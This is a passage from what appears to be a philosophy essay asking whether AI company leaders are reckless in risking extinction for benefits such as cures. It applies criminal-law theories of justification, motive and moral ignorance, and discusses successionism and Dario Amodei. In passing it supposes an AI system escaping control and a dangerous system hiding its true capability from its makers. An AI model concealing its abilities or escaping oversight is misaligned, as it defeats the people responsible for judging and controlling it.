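A constable named Dadson was guarding a copse from which people had been stealing wood. A man came out carrying some, ignored Dadson's calls to stop and ran. Dadson could not stop him any other way, so he fired. Everyone in the case assumed that the law allowed people to wound an escaping felon to arrest him. But stealing wood was a felony only if the thief already had two convictions for it. This thief had several, but Dadson didn't know that. J. C. Smith (1989), in *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law*, recounts that the trial judge told the jury that a felony Dadson knew nothing about could not justify the shot. The jury convicted him, and the judges who reviewed the case upheld the conviction.

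Glanville Williams, a leading scholar of English criminal law, thought the ruling was wrong. He argued that it would make a British soldier a murderer if he killed an enemy in battle, believing him to be his own drill sergeant. Smith replies that murder means killing someone "under the Queen's peace", which an enemy soldier is not, so the soldier needs no justification. Dadson did need one, because he had deliberately shot and wounded a man. Smith thinks whether the law should give him one is a matter of policy, not logic. He sees good reason to forbid people to shoot unless they know of a justification, since it was pure chance that this thief had a record.

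### Deeds and reasons

On the deeds theory, Dadson's shot was justified. Robinson, the theory's best-known defender, argues in *Competing Theories of Justification* (1996) that conduct is justified when it avoids a greater harm or advances a greater good. In *Objective Versus Subjective Justification* (2009), he explains that the agent's beliefs are irrelevant because justifications set out in advance what everyone may do. If the law is meant to have constables shoot fleeing felons, then Dadson did what the next constable is meant to do, and his ignorance affects only how we should judge him.

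George Fletcher opposed Robinson in a 1975 article, "The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason". In his encyclopedia entry *Justification*, Fletcher imagines a patient who hits his doctor, perhaps out of anger about the fee, without knowing that the doctor was about to kill him by injecting air into his veins. Fletcher thinks the blow is unjustified, because a justification is a good reason for breaking a rule and the patient can't act on a reason he doesn't know about. So Fletcher requires the justifying facts to exist and the agent to know of them and act on them.

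The public seems to side with Robinson. *Testing Competing Theories of Justification* (Robinson and Darley 1998) found in experiments that ordinary people's intuitions fit the deeds theory and not the reasons theory. This finding is useful to a legislator who wants verdicts that people will accept. But someone can be glad of what the patient did and still think badly of him for doing it.

The two sides may also disagree less than they suppose. Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, describes a case in which Jill shoots Earl dead in a restaurant because she doesn't like his nose. She doesn't know that Earl is about to murder a business rival, or that shooting him is the only way to prevent it. Westen points out that on either theory Jill is guilty of attempted murder, because she did everything she thought necessary to kill a man without justification. The theories differ only about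 whether she is also guilty of murder.

Westen borrows an idea from Plato's *Laws*. A person who tries to kill and fails deserves as much punishment as one who succeeds, but a community may reasonably impose less when it is relieved at the outcome. People would be relieved that Jill stopped Earl, so Westen would punish her only for the attempt. He thinks the moral issues are the same when someone is reckless about causing harm. If so, a developer who knowingly endangered everyone purely for money, with no idea that anyone else would benefit, would be culpable even if the system later prevented a plague.

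Risk poses another difficulty for the deeds theory. To someone who knew all the facts, there would be no 10% chance of extinction, because the system would either kill everyone or not. Ferzan (2012), in *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?*, argues that Robinson himself doesn't judge risks this way. In her example, Alex's passenger turns green and starts vomiting. He thinks she may be dying and runs a red light to reach a hospital, but she is only hungover. Judged by the facts, Alex endangered people for nothing. But Robinson defines a prohibited risk by what a reasonable person would have thought, so under his definition Alex hasn't created one. Ferzan says Robinson must choose whether he is a deeds theorist or "a reasons theorist in disguise".

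Her objection seems right, but it doesn't refute all of the deeds theory. A deeds theorist can judge a risk by the evidence available beforehand and still say that it makes no difference whether the person who took it was generous or greedy.

### Benefits that the developer knows about

The heads of AI companies know about the possible cures and often talk about them, so they are not in Dadson's position. Their case depends on whether a benefit counts if they know about it but would have gone ahead without it.

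Alexander and Ferzan say that it matters why an agent takes a risk. Simons quotes their proposed jury instruction, under which jurors would consider the reasons that moved the agent and "any other reason that might justify his conduct of which he is aware". Their position falls between Robinson's and Fletcher's. Under this instruction, the thief's record doesn't count in Dadson's favour because he didn't know about it, but it would have if he had known, even if he had fired for some other reason.

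The courts have sometimes been stricter. Smith describes the case of Private Thain, a British soldier in Northern Ireland who shot dead an unarmed young man who was running away. Thain said he had fired in self-defence, but the judges didn't believe him. His lawyer also argued that the shot could have been justified as a way to make an arrest. But Thain had testified that he had decided not to shoot for that purpose, so the court held that he couldn't rely on that justification. Alexander and Ferzan would at least have considered the arrest when judging whether the shot was justified.

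Their rule is easier to assess when the risk is small, as in Frankie's careful drive to commit a murder. Simons thinks that dropping a friend at the shops probably justifies the drive. A reasons theorist could agree, because in Simons' version the lift is one of Frankie's own reasons for taking the car instead of her bicycle.

Suppose instead that Frankie would have driven anyway, doesn't care whether her friend gets to the shops, and lets her come along only because refusing would look odd. On Alexander and Ferzan's rule, the lift still counts, because Frankie knows about it. That seems right, and we can accept it while still condemning the murder she is planning. The pedestrians face the same tiny risk as before, and the friend still gets to the shops. Frankie's indifference to her passenger doesn't give the pedestrians a stronger complaint about her driving.

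However, Alexander and Ferzan also count evil reasons against an agent. If Frankie's wish to kill weighs minus 300, as it did for the ferry driver who hated the man on the crossing, no trip to the shops can outweigh it. To excuse the drive, we have to leave the murder out of the calculation, perhaps because she can still change her mind when she arrives. Money and glory don't usually raise this problem, since wanting them is not evil. In their scheme, a trivial reason does not change culpability. A greedy developer can therefore be credited with every benefit she knows about, and her greed need not count against her.

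Some theorists will find this too generous. Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, imagines that an attacker means to push a woman aside and kill the person behind her. The woman kills the attacker merely to avoid being pushed, knowing but not caring that she is also saving a life. Edwards thinks she is culpable and has no justification. The woman treated a push as a good enough reason to kill, and the life she saved played no part in her thinking.

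However, she killed the attacker intentionally, and AI developers don't intend to kill anyone. According to Edwards, the legal theorist Andrew Simester requires the right motive only for wrongs that the agent intends. If the agent merely foresees the wrong, she only has to know of a sufficient reason for what she is doing. This distinction is sensible because most people who impose risks at work do it partly or wholly for the wages, and a bus driver doesn't have to care about his passengers to be justified in driving them through a crowded town.

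### Four developers

The table compares four developers who have all estimated the risks and benefits correctly, so they know how they may harm or help people.

| | Acts for the public good | Acts for money and glory |
|---|---|---|
| The project is worth its risk | Justified on the deeds theory and the reasons theory. Not culpable for Alexander and Ferzan. | Justified on the deeds theory. Unjustified on Fletcher's reasons theory. Not culpable for Alexander and Ferzan, because she knows of the benefits. |
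| The project is not worth its risk | Unjustified on the deeds theory and the reasons theory. Culpable for Alexander and Ferzan, despite her good intentions. | Unjustified on the deeds theory and the reasons theory. Culpable for Alexander and Ferzan. |

The theories disagree only about the greedy developer whose project is worth its risk. Fletcher's requirement has an awkward result in this case. If a vaccine's benefits clearly justified its dangers, it would be strange to tell the company selling it to stop until its directors cared less about profit, because stopping would harm patients.

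The well-meaning developer whose project is not worth its risk estimates the odds correctly but gives the cures too much weight. Her motive doesn't reduce the danger to anyone, though it may make us like her better. Westen (2004), in *An Attitudinal Theory of Excuse*, holds that a wrongdoer is blameless if she acted out of proper respect for the interests the law protects. That might excuse someone who weighed everyone's interests properly but was misinformed about the danger. The excuse is weaker for someone who knew the danger and gave other people's lives too little weight.

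Most people will think the greedy developer in the bottom row is worse than the well-meaning one. Alexander and Ferzan's formula gives them the same score if they have the same beliefs and the desire for money counts as merely trivial. If seeking a fortune by endangering everyone counts as antisocial, the greedy developer scores worse. Sarch observes that in criminal law, motive mostly doesn't affect guilt but does affect the sentence. The moral charge may work similarly. Both developers are reckless, and their motives affect how harshly we should judge them.

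Real developers probably have mixed motives. This makes no difference on the deeds theory, but a reasons theorist has to decide which motives count. Edwards describes two answers. The legal philosopher John Gardner thought it enough to act for one of several reasons that together outweigh the reasons against. A developer who cared only about money could pass this test if money and cures together justified the risk, which seems too lenient. For intended wrongs, Simester requires the agent's own reason to be weighty enough by itself. If we applied this requirement to risks as well, a developer who wanted both cures and a fortune would pass as long as the cures alone justified the risk. She wouldn't have to be willing to work for nothing, just as a surgeon who would retire if the hospital stopped paying him can still operate in order to save the patient.

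Developers with mixed motives also tend to make different decisions for different reasons. A founder might build an AI system to cure cancer, then release it in March instead of September to beat a rival to a contract. The cures may justify building the system without justifying the extra danger of releasing it early. They help justify the early release only if it brings them sooner, and only by as much as those six months are worth. Asking why a company made a particular choice is therefore usually more useful than asking why its founder went into AI.

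### What an act means

Someone may still feel that something is wrong with a developer who gambles with everyone's lives for money, even if the gamble is worth taking. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the contractualist T. M. Scanlon offers a way to explain this by distinguishing whether an act is permissible from what it means. An act's permissibility generally depends on the considerations for and against it, while its meaning depends on the agent's reasons for doing it and what those reasons imply about her relations with other people.

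Suppose a man visits his dying aunt every Sunday only because he hopes to inherit her house. She enjoys the company, and it would be absurd to tell him to stay at home until he grows fond of her. His visits are permissible, and he can't become fond of her just by deciding to. But if she finds out why he comes, she will have good reason to think less of him and perhaps to change her will.

The greedy developer with the worthwhile project is in much the same position. She is justified in taking the risk, but the people she endangers have learned that their safety had little to do with her decision. She might have taken the same risk even if the cures had been less likely. They can resent that, because it shows a lack of the regard that Strawson thought we demand of one another. But recklessness also requires an unjustifiable risk, so she is callous rather than reckless.

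This defence is available only if she has found out that the project is worth its risk. Edwards describes a doctor who thinks a patient's consent is irrelevant and doesn't properly check whether he has given it. She operates and prolongs his life, and he had in fact consented. Edwards thinks she is still culpable, because his consent made no difference to her. A developer who never checks whether the benefits are large enough to justify the danger is like this doctor. If they turn out to be large enough, she was lucky, and she was still reckless as well as callous if she realised that they might not be.

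### Would a greedy developer look as hard?

Scanlon allows that motives can affect permissibility indirectly, because they help us predict what people will do. If a neighbour offers to hold my ladder and I learn that he hopes to inherit my house, I have a reason to climb down, because he might let me fall. A developer's motives may also affect how dangerous its systems are. Someone who will make a fortune from a release has a reason not to look very hard for problems that would delay it, and may find it easy to believe that there are none.

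Suppose two companies each build models, one in ten of which is dangerous. The first pays its testers the same whatever they find, and they catch 80% of the dangerous models. The second pays its testers a bonus when a model is released on time, and they catch only 30%. Out of 1,000 models, the first company would pass 20 dangerous ones and 900 safe ones, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. The second would pass 70 dangerous ones and 900 safe ones, which makes the chance about 7%. Both companies can truthfully say their testers found nothing wrong with a model that passed, but the second company's model is more than three times as likely to be dangerous. A project worth a 2% risk may not be worth a 7% one, so a bad motive can move a developer from the top row of the table to the bottom.

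A founder who believes her system will save millions of lives may be as reluctant to find a reason for delay as one driven by greed, and she may feel virtuous about it. Greed can also make a company more careful if the company expects to pay for its accidents.

Outsiders also can't easily tell what motivates a developer. The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away most of their shares is some evidence that they aren't mainly after money. It is weaker evidence that they aren't after glory, since giving away a fortune would bring them plenty. Outsiders could learn more by asking who pays the testers, whether the testers can stop a release, and what happened to the last tester who tried. A company whose owners care only about money but whose testers are independent may be safer than one whose idealistic founders check their own work.

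## Does sincerely believing that the benefits outweigh the risks defeat the charge?

Suppose a founder knows that her next system might kill everyone, but sincerely believes that its benefits are worth the risk. She may say that she can't be reckless, because she thinks the risk is justified.

Whether this defence works depends on which part of the developer's belief is mistaken, if any. The belief combines an estimate of how likely the system is to kill people, an estimate of how much good it is likely to do, and a judgement about how much the deaths and the good should count. On most accounts of recklessness, an honest mistake in the estimates usually makes a person less reckless, but a mistake about how much other people's lives matter usually doesn't.

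### Mistakes about the facts

Suppose the ferry driver has read in the local paper that the council has moved the pedestrian crossing to the other end of the village. The paper is wrong, but she believes it and takes the bend at sixty, thinking she is very unlikely to hit anyone. American and English courts would both ask what risk she was aware of, so her mistake counts in her favour. It doesn't show that she cared too little about the pedestrian. A mistake about the benefits can also count in someone's favour, as it does for Alex, who ran a red light because he thought his hungover passenger was dying.

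Simons tests this approach with an arithmetic example. Suppose Red, the driver who runs a red light, thinks she has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian and that anyone she hits has a 20% chance of serious injury. Together these figures imply a 2% chance that she will seriously injure someone, but she might add them instead of multiplying and get 30%. Alexander and Ferzan would have to judge her by the 30%. They could reply that only her final estimate matters, however muddled her reasoning, but Simons points out that she may never have combined the figures.

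Some AI developers may be in the same position. Someone who thinks a system has a 20% chance of escaping, and that an escaped system would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, has accepted a 10% risk of extinction. It would be odd to excuse her because she never multiplied the two numbers.

A belief doesn't have to be reasonable to make someone blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes Gideon Rosen's case of Dorfman, who buys arsenic to poison his wife. The chemist is notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so it is unreasonable for Dorfman to trust him. This time the arsenic is real, and Dorfman's wife dies. Dorfman is surely as much to blame as if he had bought it from an honest chemist.

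If someone can be blamed for an act she unreasonably believes is dangerous, perhaps she should escape blame for one she unreasonably believes is safe. Alexander and Ferzan accept this. But someone who is confident without good reason has often passed up a chance to check, and other people may die as a result. She may be negligent even if she is not reckless.

### Mistakes about what matters

Alexander and Ferzan are much less forgiving about values than about estimates of risk. Simons illustrates this with another version of Sam and Ruth, the couple who leave their child in the bath during a dinner party. This time they remember the child, but they sincerely believe that the chance of drowning is one in 1,000 and that uninterrupted conversation with their guests is worth the risk. Alexander and Ferzan accept the couple's estimate of the risk, but not their view that the conversation is worth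 it.

If each person's own weighing of risks and benefits settled whether they were reckless, the people who cared least about others would be the hardest to blame. Alexander and Ferzan write that a person's belief that her lack of concern is justifiable "cannot make it so". Simons agrees that letting such a belief settle the matter would be hard to accept, since it would give terrorists a full defence whenever they sincerely believed in their cause.

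The Model Penal Code makes a similar distinction in its defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse. Section 3.02 relies on the defendant's own belief that her conduct was necessary to avoid some harm. But the court decides whether that harm was worse than the one the law forbids.

So others share Alexander and Ferzan's view, but Simons thinks the two rely on a standard they had rejected. They oppose punishing negligence partly because they think any account of what a "reasonable person" would have noticed is arbitrary. They argue that a reasonable person with exactly Ruth's thoughts would forget the bath too, and that one who knew everything would not need to estimate risks. Yet their proposed jury instruction asks whether the defendant "grossly deviated from what an ordinary, reasonable, law-abiding actor would do". Simons asks why this standard can be used to judge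 what Ruth should have valued but not what she should have noticed. He also observes that ordinary people and reasonable people are not the same.

He concedes that the test is less worrying when it limits punishment to gross departures from reasonable conduct than when it extends punishment to people who saw no danger. But he doubts that Alexander and Ferzan can separate facts from values so neatly. Sam and Ruth's excessive interest in their guests might lead them to gamble with the child's life or to forget the child, and it is hard to see why the same bad values should make them culpable in the first case but innocent in the second.

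The charge of inconsistency seems right. It is a reason to blame some people who fail to notice a danger, but it doesn't justify letting everyone decide for themselves how to weigh benefits against risks.

An outside standard is harder to apply to AI than to a dinner party, because thoughtful people disagree about how to weigh the benefits and risks, including how much future generations count. This leaves no single correct figure to hold developers to. The standard can still rule out some views, such as that a founder's place in history is worth the lives of a million strangers. A developer deserves more patience if her weighting is one that thoughtful people defend. But if she takes the side that favours an early launch on every disputed question, we may wonder whether her wish to launch early shaped her views.

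### Would it be a loss if AI replaced us?

A few people in AI hold values well outside that range. They think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay critical of this view, calls it successionism and distinguishes two routes to it.

Some successionists value intelligence and think that more intelligent beings are our rightful heirs. Rich Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, was asked about AI causing human extinction and replied that if people really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". Larry Page, a former chief executive of Google, reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step".

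Others reach a similar conclusion through utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AIs could be much happier than people and far more numerous, the best use of the world's resources might be to make AIs happy. Suppose AI successors would live a trillion lives, each as good as ours. The eight billion people alive today are less than 1% of that number. A founder who reasoned this way could believe that her system had a 10% chance of killing everyone and hardly regard it as a danger.

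It isn't clear how many people who work on AI believe this. AI Frontiers quotes one researcher, Andrew Critch at Berkeley, who estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because it will be morally superior. The essay also claims that utilitarians have great influence at the leading companies, but much of its evidence is that people there have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

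Successionism depends partly on AI systems being able to feel, and nobody knows whether they can. If they can't, a galaxy full of them would contain no happiness, and a utilitarian founder who replaced humanity with them would have destroyed everything she cared about. She can't treat AI successors as a full replacement for humanity unless she is sure they would be conscious and their lives would go well.

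But suppose she is sure and right. Conscious AIs would matter, and caring about them would be no vice. The founder's mistake is to regard people as replaceable, like the farmer's cows, and so to think that the AIs' happiness makes up for killing the people who are already here. If someone kills me and a more cheerful person moves into my house, there may be more happiness on my street, but nobody has compensated me.

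### Can a moral mistake be innocent?

The founder may have read widely, listened to her critics and still concluded that replacing humanity would be no loss. Rosen thinks a person can be blameless for acting on a terrible moral belief. Harman (2011) sets out Rosen's argument in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* and then rejects its conclusion.

Rosen's argument begins with Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee believing that it is sugar. She seems to be to blame only if her ignorance is her own fault. Rosen thinks it is her fault only if she neglected to do something she should have done to inform herself, such as ask a question or stop to think. But she may not have realised that she ought to ask. In that case she also neglected to ask out of ignorance, and she is to blame for that only if some earlier omission was her fault. Rosen concludes that people are to blame only if the wrong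 can be traced back to something they did while knowing that they shouldn't.

Rosen applies the same reasoning to moral ignorance. An ancient slaveholder might know exactly what his slaves suffer and still think slavery permissible, because nobody around him has ever suggested otherwise. He thinks about morality as much as anyone else. Rosen holds that this slaveholder does wrong but is not to blame.

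Harman answers part of this argument with another poisoning case. Alice thinks a white powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and she spoons it into Bob's coffee anyway. She is plainly to blame, no matter how she came to be unsure. Rosen later accepted this. So a founder who only half believes that AI could replace us without loss can't use her ignorance as an excuse. Unlike the slaveholder, she has also heard from plenty of people that she is wrong.

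In *Ignorance of Wrongdoing and Mens Rea* (2022), Douglas Husak reaches a conclusion close to Rosen's by comparing mistakes of fact with mistakes of law. He borrows an example of two men who go hunting on 30 April, the day before the season opens. Mr Fact thinks it is already 1 May. Mr Law knows the date but thinks the season opens on 30 April. The law may well acquit Mr Fact, but it gives Mr Law no defence. Husak says that nearly all his students think the law should treat the two men alike, and he agrees.

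In Husak's other example, Darryl and Kevin are both mentally ill, and each kills his wife on the advice of a dog he considers infallible. Darryl thinks she is a hostile Martian. Kevin knows she is human but thinks God requires her death. In a state without a separate insanity defence, Darryl has a defence to murder because he doesn't know he is killing a person, while Kevin probably has none. Husak finds this result indefensible, and most people will probably agree with him about Kevin. But they may excuse Kevin because of his illness rather than his mistake about morality.

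Husak doubts that mental illness is what matters. He thinks that even a sane person who kills at what he takes to be God's command is a poor candidate for criminal blame. Guillaume Verdon, one of the successionists quoted in AI Frontiers, says that we should follow the "will of the universe". A founder who endangered everyone to follow that will could make much the same plea as the person who killed for God. Simons wanted to avoid this result, and it is difficult to accept, though Husak allows that moral ignorance may sometimes reduce blame without removing it.

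According to the publisher's summary of his earlier book *Ignorance of law*, Husak bases his position on the claim that nobody can be at fault for failing to respond to reasons she doesn't believe she has. *Is Akrasia Necessary for Culpability?* (2018) argues that this position is in tension with his own view that blame depends on how people respond to reasons. The driver's case illustrates the tension, because a man on the crossing gives her a reason to brake whether or not she thinks his life is worth braking for.

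Husak also thinks someone can be reckless about morality itself, if she realises that what she is doing may well be wrong and does it anyway. For example, he isn't sure whether he ought to let his cat roam outdoors, but some days he lets it out anyway. He would blame such a person less than someone who knows she is doing wrong, but more than someone who never thinks she might be.

In their 2018 book, Alexander and Ferzan deny that anyone can be reckless by acting while unsure whether the act is wrong. They say that a father who wonders whether morality requires an honour killing can only conclude that it does or that it doesn't, and that "there is no middle ground". Husak says he can't see why, and the claim is strange, since people are often unsure about right and wrong. Many AI developers must sometimes wonder whether they have any right to risk other people's lives. If they go ahead without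 settling the question, they are a little like Alice with her spoon.

In *Moral Ignorance*, a chapter of the same book, Alexander and Ferzan (2018) take moral ignorance more seriously than they had before. In 2009 they more or less asserted that bad values are no defence. They now acknowledge that their theory presupposes a person who can see that other people's interests give her a reason not to endanger them. They consider people who see no moral reasons at all, such as psychopaths, and people who can't see how strong those reasons are or who mistake what they are. In *Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan on Omissions and Normative Ignorance*, Husak calls the new treatment a clear improvement. It raises the question of whether someone who gave others too little weight was capable of giving them more. A founder who can explain at length why it matters to cure strangers of cancer would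 have trouble claiming that she was incapable of giving other people's interests more weight.

Harman thinks that many people who sincerely believe they are acting rightly are still blameworthy, even if they formed their moral beliefs with proper care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he may have an excuse. But if he knew that Mary would be hurt, then on Harman's view he was aware of what made his act wrong, and it doesn't matter that he thought it was fine. Believing that Mary's injury hardly matters is itself the disregard for her that we blame him for.

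Harman holds this view even though she stresses, in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?* (2019), that smart, thoughtful people who are trying to live morally often get moral questions wrong.

Harman seems to be right about the successionist founder. The people she endangers want her to give their lives some weight, and she has told them, after careful thought, that their deaths would be no great loss. They don't need to know how she came to that view to resent it. But Rosen's argument may affect how much they should blame her. A founder who picked up her views from teachers she admired, and reluctantly accepted their conclusion, seems less bad than one who adopted them because they removed an obstacle to her plans.

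### Beliefs that are themselves reckless

Section 3.09(2) of the Model Penal Code limits when people who use force can rely on a sincere belief that they are justified. Suppose a man hears someone in his garden at night and believes it is an armed burglar. He realises it might be his neighbour looking for her cat, but he shoots without calling out and kills her. His sincere belief is still a defence to a charge of killing her purposely or knowingly. But if he was reckless in forming that belief, it is no defence to manslaughter, for which recklessness is enough. If he was merely negligent, he loses the defence only against crimes of negligence.

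Section 3.02(2) applies the same rule to people who claim to have chosen the lesser evil. Someone who was reckless in judging her conduct necessary can't use that judgment as a defence to a crime of recklessness. Suppose a developer strongly suspects that her company's forecasts of medical progress are inflated, but relies on them to approve a dangerous launch without asking anyone to check them. She may sincerely think the benefits probably outweigh the risks, but under a moral version of the Code's rule, that belief would not protect her from the charge of recklessness.

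The section also denies the defence to people who recklessly brought about the situation in which they had to choose between evils. This could matter to a company that says it must build dangerous systems because its rivals will. If the company helped start the race and realised at the time how dangerous a race could become, it would struggle to use the race as its justification.

### The shipowner

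The man in the garden still had some doubt when he fired, unlike the shipowner in *The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford. The shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea, and he knows that it is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. It occurs to him that he ought to have it overhauled, which would be expensive. But he tells himself that it has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence and stops suspecting the builders of dishonesty. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

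Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty of the passengers' deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". In his view, the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The case goes beyond ordinary wilful blindness because the shipowner sincerely believed the ship was safe, whereas a courier who refuses to open his suitcase still suspects what might be inside.

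It is not obvious what the shipowner did wrong, since nobody can simply decide what to believe. One answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to look for what Holly Smith calls a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. John might have thrown away the treadmill's instructions without reading them. The shipowner failed to order an overhaul, and he still had doubts when he first put it off. Even Alexander and Ferzan could blame him for that choice, as they blame the man who notices his brakes are soft and decides not to write himself a note.

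The harder case is a shipowner who never notices that he is avoiding the truth. Harman discusses Michelle Moody-Adams's argument that people who profited from practices such as slavery had a motive not to examine them closely. They may have avoided awkward facts without realising it. Rosen can't easily blame such people, because they never did anything they knew to be wrong. FitzPatrick argues in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* that they can still be culpable if their ignorance comes from vices they exercised voluntarily.

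Harman describes one of FitzPatrick's examples, Mr Potter, the businessman from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. He closes a business, which puts many people out of work, and thinks he is being permissibly aggressive when he is being ruthless. FitzPatrick says this isn't a hard moral question, so Mr Potter can't have thought about it properly. That inference is much less safe for AI, because whether curing most diseases could justify some risk of extinction is a hard question, and a developer who gets it wrong may have thought about it very carefully.

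### Is Dario Amodei a shipowner?

Häggström suspects Amodei of something like the shipowner's fault. He writes that Amodei is highly motivated to press ahead, probably more by glory and ambition than by money. He adds that high intelligence does not reliably protect people against motivated reasoning, which is finding arguments for what they already want to believe. He worries that Bostrom's calculation will encourage Amodei further.

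Häggström's evidence comes mainly from Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In it, Amodei is sceptical of a well-known argument that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to seek power. He says people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often such tidy stories turn out to be wrong. Häggström accepts that Amodei may have learned something from experience, but says he owes the public the actual reasoning. Häggström also objects to Amodei's podcast remark that if a company had AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", "we would know it", because a dangerous system might hide how clever it was. Häggström finds the essay's last paragraph, about courage and winning, alarmingly heroic.

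None of this proves much about Amodei's mind. People with no stake in AI also trust their professional experience and write stirring conclusions. Having a motive to believe something doesn't show that the motive produced the belief, or that the belief is false. Amodei has also put the chance of disaster as high as 25%, and someone fooling himself about the danger would probably have given a lower number.

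Amodei could, however, be frank about the danger and still deceive himself about the reasons for going ahead. Clifford's shipowner had to believe that his ship was sound, but the head of an AI company can admit that AI may be catastrophic if he also believes that people will die without it, or that a less responsible developer would otherwise build it. Critics looking for wishful thinking might therefore learn more from what Amodei says about the need to hurry than from his estimates of the risk.

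An executive can also ask how far to trust his own conviction. Suppose he would conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks in 95% of cases where they do and, because he wants to go ahead, in 80% of cases where they don't. If the two kinds of case are equally common, his conclusion raises the chance that he is right from 50% to only about 54%. Someone with nothing at stake might also reach that conclusion in 95% of cases where it is true, but in only 10% of cases where it is false. Her conclusion would raise the chance to about 90%.

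An executive who knows this about himself knows that his sincerity is poor evidence that he is right. If he relies on it and goes ahead without asking anyone with a smaller stake in the answer, he knowingly takes the risk that he has talked himself into his belief. That belief may then be reckless in much the same way as the belief of the man in the garden.

### The same launch, decided four ways

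Suppose that, on a fair reading of the evidence, a new system has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people and a 20% chance of saving a billion lives that would be lost if its makers waited. That amounts to 800 million expected deaths and 200 million expected lives saved. Ana, Ben, Clara and David each run a company and decide to launch this system, for different reasons. Leaving aside whether anyone has consented, Alexander and Ferzan's theory would apply to them as follows.

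| | Expected deaths, as the developer sees it | Expected lives saved, as the developer sees it | Culpable for Alexander and Ferzan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana honestly underestimates the danger | 80 million | 200 million | No |
| Ben honestly overestimates the benefits | 800 million | 900 million | No |
| Clara counts AI successors as a full replacement for humanity | 800 million, which she regards as no loss | 200 million | Yes |
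| David has avoided evidence of danger | 80 million | 200 million | Not for the launch, but for avoiding the evidence |

Ana has studied the system carefully and puts the danger at 1%. Her estimate is badly wrong, but if it were right, the launch would save more people than it kills. If her research was as careful as anyone could ask, she isn't even negligent.

Ben accepts that the system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but he thinks it will save a billion lives if it doesn't. Under Alexander and Ferzan's formula, neither he nor Ana is reckless, even though he knowingly exposes everyone to ten times the risk she believes in. People who think that benefits alone can't justify risking others without their agreement will still call him reckless, because his optimism about medicine doesn't mean anyone agreed to the risk. They can make the same complaint about Ana.

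Clara is right about every fact in the example. By her own values, the launch saves 200 million lives and has no downside, but by the outside standard it falls short by 600 million lives. Rosen would excuse her if she had formed her moral views with enough care. Harman would not, and the people Clara might kill have more reason to resent her than to resent Ana.

David launches in June, sincerely believing, as Ana does, that the danger is 1%. But in January he thought it was 10%, which meant 800 million expected deaths. An outside review would have taken a month and, if the system was lethal, had an even chance of revealing this in time to stop the launch. By his January estimate, the review would therefore prevent 400 million expected deaths. Even if the system could end all death, a month's delay would have meant at most about five million more deaths. He cancelled the review because he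 knew that bad news would be hard to ignore, and that without it he would soon persuade himself that the danger was lower, as he had by June.

On the day of the launch, Ana and David would truthfully give an interviewer the same answers. An investigator could tell them apart only by finding out what David believed in January and why he cancelled the review.

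## Is a developer less reckless for sharing the danger?

Clifford's shipowner stayed on land and collected the insurance. If he had sailed with the emigrants and taken his own children, most of us would think better of him. AI developers do share the danger they create. In January 2023 Sam Altman said that if AI went badly it would be "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*). A person who would die in the catastrophe he is risking doesn't seem callous, and he can hardly be exploiting the people who would die with him.

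The idea that sharing the danger makes a developer less reckless combines three claims. The first is that developers can't really believe the danger is great, or they would not expose themselves to it. The second is that imposing a risk on other people is fairer if you also bear it. The third is that someone who treats other lives as he treats his own has shown them enough regard. A developer might be entitled to one of these defences but not the others.

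### Evidence of what the developer believes

In 2002, Thomas Essary collided with a car while crossing an Alabama highway. On the other driver's account, he had rolled past a stop sign and tried to cross through the gap between two cars. The three women in the car he hit sued him for wantonness, which in Alabama means acting while aware that injury is likely. In *Ex parte Thomas Wade Essary* (2007), most of the judges on the Supreme Court of Alabama rejected the claim. One of their reasons was that a crash would have been as dangerous for Essary as for anyone else. They didn't expect a sober man to do something self-destructive, so they inferred that he probably hadn't thought a crash was likely.

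That is a sensible guess about a driver whose thoughts nobody knows, but Chief Justice Cobb pointed out in dissent that other evidence can defeat it. There is plenty of other evidence about AI developers. Evan Hubinger, for example, has said what he thinks about extinction, so we don't need to infer it from the fact that he shares the danger.

If a developer claims that the danger is small, his own exposure to it suggests that he is sincere, but not that he is right. The essay from If Anyone Builds It lists inventors who were harmed by their own work. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. An honest mistake about the danger may still defeat a charge of recklessness, though not always one of negligence.

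Sharing the danger is also weaker evidence for AI developers than it was for Essary, who could have avoided a crash by waiting. A developer who stops may be in nearly as much danger as before, because its rivals will carry on. The essay describes an engineer who thinks that everyone will probably die but that her own work hardly affects the odds. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction at 20% if she turns down a job at an AI company and 20.1% if she takes it. If she has 40 years left, taking the job shortens her life expectancy by about 15 days, which many people would accept for a very large salary. But across eight billion people, the same increase in risk amounts to eight million expected deaths, and her own exposure gives her a reason to protect only her own life.

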